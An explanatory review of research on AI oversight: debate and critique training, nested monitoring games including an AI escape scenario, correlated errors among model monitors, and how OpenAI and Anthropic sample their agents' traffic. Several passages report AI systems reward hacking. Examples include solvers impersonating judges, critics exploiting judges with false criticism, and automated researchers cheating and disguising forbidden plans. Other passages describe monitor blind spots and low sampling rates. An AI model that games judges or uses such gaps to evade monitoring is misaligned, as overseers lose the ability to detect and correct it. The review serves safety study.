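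A chain of overseers fails if any step fails, whereas adding members to a panel in the beta-factor model can't make the joint miss rate worse. Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' success rates as if they were independent, but acknowledge that real steps may affect one another, making errors either worse or milder.

They then applied the model to the slopes they had measured, choosing the best number of steps for each game.

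| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Overseen system's rating as ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Even the result for Debate is poor, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All these rates fall as the gap widens. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range, but the overseers' early lead disappears as both sides become more capable, and after that a single step is best.

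A monitor can have a low success rate for reasons other than the capability gap. In Wargames, an escaper's general ability hardly affected its rating, so a monitor with such a low rate against a more capable system would also lose most of its games against an equally capable one. The company would need a better way of monitoring, such as stricter limits on what the AI can do, more than a smarter monitor.

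Engels and colleagues suggest that the failure rate of such a chain in more realistic tests could be used to estimate the chance that people lose control of powerful AI. Suppose companies had to repeat the whole process, with the same chance *p* of permanent failure each time. The chance that people were still in control would halve every ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *p*) repetitions. That is 69 repetitions if *p* is 1%, about seven if it is 10%, and about one at the 48.3% failure rate in Debate.

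### What games and chat ratings leave out

The games cannot give a realistic value of *p*. In each one, the researchers tell a system to defeat the oversight, so the results don't measure how often a real system would try. They also don't measure how well a system would deceive its overseer if it had developed its own aims in training, instead of following an instruction to deceive.

Some simplifications make oversight look easier than it is. The flaws in Backdoor Code are often obvious to a person, and each is contained in one short program, whereas a real attack could be spread across many files. Debate assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, which rules out collusion. Wargames could make oversight look easier or harder than it is, because the narrator, a language model, decides whether each escape succeeds. The narrator also tended to reuse material. A scientist named Dr Anya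 Sharma, whom the AI tries to manipulate, appears in 12% of the transcripts.

The estimates also go beyond the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% success rate for overseers must come from extending the fitted lines past the models tested. Those models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far less capable than current systems. Chatbot Arena scores also partly measure how much people like a model's answers, so a 400-point gap might correspond to a larger or smaller gap in the ability to write or detect a backdoor.

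### Debate and weak-to-strong training before 2026

Earlier debate experiments often let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate if the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers strengthened debaters by generating many arguments and keeping those a second model preferred. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

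*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants did not raise it. But judges who read two consultants arguing separately for opposite answers were right 75% of the time, compared with 77% after a debate. Most of the benefit seems to have come from hearing both sides, and little from the rebuttals. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), judges again became more accurate as debaters became better at winning, which the paper describes as fairly weak evidence that debate favours the truth.

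These gains depended partly on hiding the story from the judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports that when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Weak-to-strong training also had mixed results in experiments by Burns and colleagues. Later work by Goel and colleagues suggests that a strong model learns more from a weak model whose mistakes differ from its own.

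### Debate as a training signal

The experiments so far mostly tested whether debate helps a judge choose an answer. Kenton and colleagues tested whether it can prevent the reward hacking they had seen when a weaker judge trained a stronger model. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

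In the debate version, the model writes a solution and a copy of it writes a critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training improves both roles at once, while the judge stays fixed. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results and to train a comparison model.

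| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. This gain was small, at two percentage points, but the critique also kept accuracy near its best as training continued, which was the larger benefit. With the judge alone, accuracy declined, and a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. The solver had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of its solutions, and the judge's written assessments had shrunk from 3,000 words to 500.

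However, the critic could also hack the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though a short critique may fail to explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. By their account, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues did improve the solver's answers, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with false criticisms.

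Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver ended up about as accurate as before. This result is encouraging, but they call the test mild because an instruction is easier to abandon than an aim acquired in training. The experiment also used problems with definite answers. A judge may find it much harder to tell good reasoning from merely persuasive reasoning when experts disagree.

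### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming and logic tasks in which the judge could see the whole problem. One model proposed an answer and argued for it. In one of the two conditions, a copy of that model also said whether it agreed and why. The judge then labelled the answer right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues scored the labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

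| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, could be chance |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, could be chance |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
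| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's ability to recognise a wrong answer was a better predictor of whether it helped than the size of the gap in problem-solving. The critic helped in the pairs with the two largest gaps, but also in the pair with the smallest. Where the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked its claims, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judges also checked the answers much less often when a critic was present, and summarised its opinion instead. A company could have the same problem if it added a second monitor and the first stopped reading carefully.

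Almost all the benefit came from one critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs of models, so they treat their explanation as a hypothesis. Reliable tests are also hard to build. A related post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that machine-generated answer labels were often wrong, so the researchers had to drop several sets of problems.

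Elasky and colleagues also describe earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. Whether critics keep pace with the systems they criticise therefore depends on which of these abilities grows faster.

### Human judges and the effect of rhetoric

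Debate helped human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues on little-known scientific topics. This result is more convincing because talking to a capable model was not enough to help, as people who questioned a single AI consultant went from 51.3% correct to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

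Groups of people did better still, with a weighted vote among several judges raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of panels of three to seven AI judges, and adding judges did not help. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

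Rhetorical tricks can also sway people who judge AI debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a trick, such as technical jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to bias how people read what followed. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They helped both sides accusing the culprit and sides accusing an innocent person.

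This result may overstate the danger. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge and had swayed none in the wrong direction. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent could point out the trick. Still, training rewards whatever wins, and debaters trained long enough against human judges might discover tricks that work better than these four.

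### AI researchers against 28 human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI could find training methods that make other models safer. (A version on Anthropic's blog has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) They chose ten failures:

- flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes
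- complying with harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- obeying instructions hidden in documents
- seeking power
- deception
- making unsupported claims
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper and trained a small public model for about half an hour. It then received a score, shared the result with the others and tried again. The score combined three to five public tests, and a method that failed to improve any one of them got zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one safety test hidden.

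The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on the hidden tests, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a final check.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the humans closed 20%. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour in computing, and the humans received $150. Starting the AI from a human idea did not improve its results.

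Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct contest. The people had to submit an idea without seeing its score, while the AI could revise its work repeatedly. The AI's result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which exaggerates its quality. Stronger researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time. The experiment does show that AI can try many ideas cheaply when people have already built good tests.

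Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about work that no test can settle, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. They add that some failures have no test because nobody has seen them yet, and that others might appear only after days of work, which would make each experiment slow. The AI systems doing the research also cheated. In 26 of the 39 known cases, they resubmitted a method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of these attempts reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but Chen and colleagues warn that a system that tried harder to hide its cheating might do better.

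### How far the results depend on the capability gap

In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 corrected small models that were far less capable than it was, which is easier than supervising a more capable model. The exception is the trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. They rate Sonnet 5 at 156 and Opus 4.8 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises results from many tests. The trial is good evidence that AI can help to align a successor of about its own ability, but it can't show what happens when the successor is much more capable.

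Kenton and colleagues tested a wider capability gap by weakening their judge, stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to under 50 words. The solver then hacked the judge faster. A critique slowed this down, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further, almost restoring the accuracy the normal judge had achieved with one critique. Extra argument can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness. But the arguments became worse, with the critic often inventing quotations and the solver replying with capital letters and accusations.

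Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, report their largest gains when the judge is much weaker than the models advising it. In their method, two models that disagree look for the source of the disagreement and can change their minds. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, about what they would get by guessing between a right and a wrong answer. The method helps weak judges because they mostly have to accept what the stronger models agree on, and Jiang and colleagues assume that those models are honest. Two misaligned models could agree on a false answer, and the judge would be unable to challenge it.

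The experiments support using AI overseers when the capability gap is small and people can check a sample of the verdicts. A company could reasonably have its previous model help train or check the next one, if it first tested whether the critic finds mistakes that the judge misses. The null results in the study by Elasky and colleagues and the failure of larger AI panels are reasons not to add overseers without such a test. The evidence for oversight across large gaps is mostly unfavourable. Engels and colleagues estimate poor results, and the methods that help weak judges rely on another strong model. None of these experiments tested a strong model that had acquired hidden aims in training, so they do not show whether relying on a strong model would be safe in that case, which matters most for the risk of catastrophe.

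## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistakes

Engineers were measuring how often programs fail together long before anyone used AI overseers. By the 1980s some safety-critical systems, including the flap controls of the Airbus A310, ran two separately written programs side by side, on the assumption that both would rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of that assumption.

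Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The programs decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed on the million tests, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently.

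The overlap varied widely between pairs of programs. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 97 times. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have had none in common, but they shared 94. Another California program failed 260 times, and none of those failures coincided with a failure of a Virginia program. The shared faults were often subtle. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases.

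About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of any problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second explanation could apply to AI overseers too, if developers use similar tests to decide which faults to fix. Some supporters of backup programs criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper had claimed only that backup programs might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

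In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

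Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for over half of all the failures. Voting did little against mistakes that many programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

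### A measure of shared mistakes

Joint failures are harder to interpret when models make many mistakes, or when they agree mostly because both are right. Goel and colleagues therefore devised a measure that removes the agreement two models would reach by chance. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

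The measure uses multiple-choice questions, on which each model gives every option a probability. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. To find it, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products for each question, and average the totals over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach:

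chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and m is the number of options. If m varies between questions, Goel and colleagues average 1/(m − 1) over the questions. CAPA is 0 for unrelated models. It rises towards 1 as two models' answers become more alike and is negative if they agree less often than they would by chance.

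Suppose the coding agent and its monitor answer five questions with four options each, and each model puts all its probability on one option per question.

| Question | Correct answer | Agent's answer | Monitor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | B | D |
| 4 | D | A | D |
| 5 | A | B | B |

Both models are right 60% of the time, and they give the same answer to three questions out of five, so observed agreement is 0.6. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4/3, or about 0.413. CAPA is therefore (0.6 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413), or about 0.32.

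Almost all of this similarity comes from question 5. If the monitor had answered C there, observed agreement would fall to 0.4 and CAPA to about −0.02. An older measure, error consistency, depends only on whether both models are right or both are wrong, so it is 0.17 in either case. CAPA also depends on the models' confidence. If the agent had given B a probability of 80% in question 5 and the monitor had given it 60%, with the rest on A, the question would count as 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 of an agreement instead of a full one.

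A monitor that only decides whether to flag an act can be wrong about that act in only one way. On two-option questions like this, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency if each model puts all its probability on one answer.

### Similar judges and similar teachers

Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study nine models as judges. Without an answer key, the judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam-style questions. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles other good models and should mark them highly. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's,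 although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

This is probably because a judge without an answer key relies on its own beliefs, so it accepts errors it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect. Its judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A monitor with this bias would be too lenient towards agents built like itself. If it were also less capable than the agent, it might reject some of the agent's correct work.

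Similarity also matters in weak-to-strong training, where a less able model teaches a more able one. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The student gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed from its teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The relationship was much weaker, with a correlation of −0.35, once they controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

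On average, the student started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 percentage points from training on its teacher's labels, compared with 11.2 points from training on correct answers. Some of the gain was new knowledge. The student trained on the teacher's labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and a student trained on correct answers got wrong. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student that combined all the knowledge of the two models could gain 14.1 points.

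### Whether more capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 publicly available models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On both tests, more capable models made mistakes that were more alike. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and models with a different internal design were not clearly an exception.

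Kim and colleagues found the same trend in results from two public leaderboards. They used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may converge on the wrong options closest to the truth. That would be much less worrying than a shared blind spot.

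More recent models also share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers, asking each model to pick the better answer. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When one was wrong, each of the others was wrong about 60% of the time. If they missed dangerous acts in the same pattern, β, the common-cause share in the beta-factor model, would be nearly 0.6. In the earlier invented example, AI oversight began to raise the risk when β reached about 0.25.

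However, mistakes in the answer key could explain much of this correlation, because whenever the key is wrong, judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong together. Suppose that two judges are each right 96% of the time and fail independently, but the key is wrong for 4% of the pairs. Both would appear to be about 92% accurate, like the three models in the study, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46. In the study, reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would matter much less for them. Similarity may therefore appear to rise with capability partly because models have become about as accurate as their answer keys.

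Some other high correlations are also less informative than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, measured as the difference between the forecast and what happened. Two forecasters who both correctly gave an event a 70% chance would both be off by 30 points if it happened and 70 if it didn't, so forecasters can have highly correlated errors without sharing any blind spot.

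A few results run against the trend. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored ten models on 62 questions. The weaker models' errors were strongly correlated, but those of the two best, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026 each model's open-ended writing became more repetitive, but different models' writing did not become more alike, except on some measures of overall meaning. Differences in wording are weak evidence of differences in judgement, since two monitors could reach the same wrong verdict in different words. Current models clearly still share errors, but it is uncertain whether the overlap is growing.

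### Whether a mixed group of overseers shares fewer errors

Using models from several developers seems to reduce shared mistakes less than one might hope. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, being from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 points, and sharing a basic design raised it by 7.6.

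Models sold by different companies can also have a common origin that their names don't reveal. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A company that bought one model to check the other would get almost no independent checking, and could not tell this from the suppliers' names.

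Later studies mostly agree. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Ron and colleagues looked at pairs of programs that both failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written with the same coding tool and 55% of pairs written with different tools. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found no benefit from taking the second checker from another model family. Pairing a model reluctant to reach a verdict with a more decisive one did help, though the study compared only six arrangements.

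Panels from many developers can therefore contain much less independent evidence than their size suggests. One way to express this is as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families, and with their average correlation of 0.39 they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. With unlimited judges the figure would rise only to 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independence would predict fewer than one. Questions that were hard for people accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

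People did better on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the set of questions. This comparison is biased in their favor, because the study defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people, so mistakes that most people made did not count. Still, human overseers probably bring a different perspective. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that models agreed with each other several times as much as with human readers. A person who checks a small sample may therefore catch things that another model would miss.

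Combining strong and weak models reduces shared mistakes more than combining models from different developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors by leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the main set of questions, a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set, where the leading models were less accurate, the vote of all 11 was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three.

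A weak model's mistakes may differ from other models' mistakes simply because it makes so many. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) similarly concludes that better monitors agree more, and that much of the apparent diversity in a group of weak monitors is disagreement between models that are wrong in different places.

The value of a weak second overseer depends on how the company uses its verdict. If any single flag stops a change, and errors follow the rates in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a leading model alone misses 8% of dangerous changes. Adding another leading model would reduce this to about 4.8%, while adding a small model that is wrong 34% of the time would reduce it to about 3.6%. The small model catches more of what the first one misses, even though it is much less accurate. But it would also flag about a third of all harmless changes, which would probably be too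 many for people to review. A company could use the small model only for a few high-risk changes, where a miss would be worse than a false alarm.

Another option is to give overseers different information, though there is less evidence for it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) reports that published designs usually show every monitor the whole record, and that one false document does not mislead all the monitors if they read different records. At the coding company, one monitor could read the agent's changes and another the network logs. Each would see less context, so each might miss more on its own.

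### Traits that pass through training data

Training can also make an overseer resemble the system it watches. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists sometimes picked up the obsession, even though the lists never mentioned cats. In the experiments where the trait was passed on, the teacher and student shared a base model, the version from which a developer trains its finished products.

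This matters for oversight because AI systems increasingly generate one another's training data. If the coding company trained its monitor on material written by the agent, and both had the same base model, the monitor might acquire an unwanted trait that no one could detect by reading the material. A monitor built on a different base model would be safer in this respect, even if it shared just as many exam errors with the agent by every measure.

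It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) confirms that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and that others have found it in a small Google model, but attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. If that is right, ordinary training might not transmit traits in this way. No one has shown that a trait as complicated as a willingness to hide dangerous acts would pass from agent to monitor.

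### From exam questions to dangerous acts

None of these results gives a value of β for dangerous acts. An overseer can wrongly flag harmless acts or miss dangerous ones, and most of the studies combine the equivalents of these two errors in a single figure. Only the misses affect β. Suppose two monitors read 1,000 changes, of which 50 are dangerous. Each monitor wrongly flags 100 harmless changes and misses 5 dangerous ones, so each has a miss rate of 10%.

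| Overlap between the monitors | Correlation between all errors | Dangerous changes that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same false alarms, different misses | 0.95 | 0 |
| Different false alarms, same misses | −0.06 | 5 |

A company that chose the pair with the lower correlation would get the two monitors that always miss the same dangerous changes. Real monitors will seldom be this extreme, but harmless changes greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so false alarms could easily dominate the overall correlation.

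Averages can also mislead when some judges share a bias. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* simulated cases where a group of judges with the same bias outvoted the rest. As these cases became more common, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel's apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel therefore appeared more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

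Exam results could overstate how often models would miss the same dangerous acts. Every model may get a question about an obscure fact wrong because none learned it, but any competent monitor may recognize that copying passwords to an unknown server is dangerous. Monitors can also ask for more information or pass a doubtful case to a person, while a model in an exam has to choose an answer. If some of the shared errors are mistakes in the answer key, the models share fewer errors than the results suggest, even on the exams.

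For catastrophe, monitors' mistakes probably overlap more than exam results suggest, because the acts that matter most would probably come from capable systems trying to avoid detection. A misaligned agent could look for acts that all its monitors would approve, as in the earlier example of an agent that waits for the right moment, whereas exam questions don't adapt to the models that answer them. Monitors that read the same incomplete log will also miss the same things, however different the models are.

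### What would measure β

A company could measure β more directly by staging harmless imitations of the dangerous acts it fears and running each overseer separately on all of them. It would count how many each overseer misses and how many they all miss. The overseers should have the instructions, information and alert thresholds they have in real use, since any of these could make them fail together.

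Suppose two monitors each miss 50 of 500 staged acts, and 15 of the acts they miss are the same. The joint miss rate is 3%, which gives a β of about 0.24. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only 15 joint misses. Even if the company knew the individual miss rates exactly, the 95% range for β would run from about 0.06 to 0.42. With 5,000 acts and the same rates, the range would narrow to between 0.19 and 0.30. That still includes the invented example's break-even value of 0.25, so the company would not know whether the monitors made it safer.

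The company should report results separately for each type of act, such as stealing passwords or switching off logs, because an average could hide one type that every monitor misses. It should also include acts that a capable AI system or a team of people designed to get past all the monitors at once. Comparing those results with the results for ordinary acts would show how much an intelligent adversary could exploit the overlap in what the monitors miss. Testing more than three monitors would help to distinguish shared blind spots from acts that are just hard to spot.

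Testing cannot establish that overseers are independent when joint failures are extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made this argument about backup programs at NASA, where the required failure rates were too low to confirm by experiment. To show with 95% confidence that a group of overseers will all miss the same dangerous act no more than once in 100,000 acts, a company would need to stage about 300,000 acts without a joint miss. It would also have to assume that the staged acts resembled real ones, which no number of tests can prove for systems that do not exist yet.

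## What the monitoring of deployed agents has shown

Staged acts can't show how overseers perform at work. Evidence about that comes mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which give their own agents broad access to company software and have other models watch them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this monitoring from the companies' public documents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. Carlucci is at Oxford, and one of his co-authors works at SaferAI, which models AI risks.

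In the arrangement described, an AI monitor reads a record of what the agent did, including its written reasoning. A second stage filters out false alarms and summarises what remains, and a few people read the summaries.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic watch their own agents

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic monitored | About 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Between 100% and 0.02%, depending on the kind of traffic |
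| Monitor | A frontier reasoning model | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Timing | After the session, with a delay of about 30 minutes | After the event, plus a check before each action on the main internal platform |
| What reaches people | About 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months | About 30 summaries a week in April 2026 and about 50 transcripts a week by August |

All of these figures originally came from the companies. Carlucci and colleagues took OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's April figure from company documents. Most of the later Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the report Anthropic published that month.

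OpenAI's 99.9% is the share of its coding agents' activity that it monitors, not the share of misconduct it catches. The 1,000 alerts average about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50, though the two companies may count different things. If Anthropic's summaries and transcripts are comparable, its staff read about two thirds more cases in August than in April.

Anthropic's after-the-event monitoring is much less even than OpenAI's:

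| Internal traffic | Monitor | What the monitor sees | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent set-ups | Opus 4.6 | Output only | 100% |
| Output with extended reasoning that shows signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool use by common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic that shows signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
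| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A monitor that sees only the output may not know what the agent's user asked for, so it can't always tell whether an act was authorised. The fuller monitor sees about half of the text from agent set-ups at some point, presumably because each request it samples includes the earlier conversation.

At a sampling rate of 0.2%, an agent could misbehave in about 350 separate exchanges before the monitor had an even chance of reading one of them. At 25%, three exchanges would be enough. These rates may already be out of date. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

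The monitors and the agents they watch are also all Claude models, and some of the agents are more capable than their monitors. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview often works on tasks that last hours or days. thezvi's blog commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The shared origin and the capability gap could both raise the miss rate, but nobody has published enough to estimate by how much.

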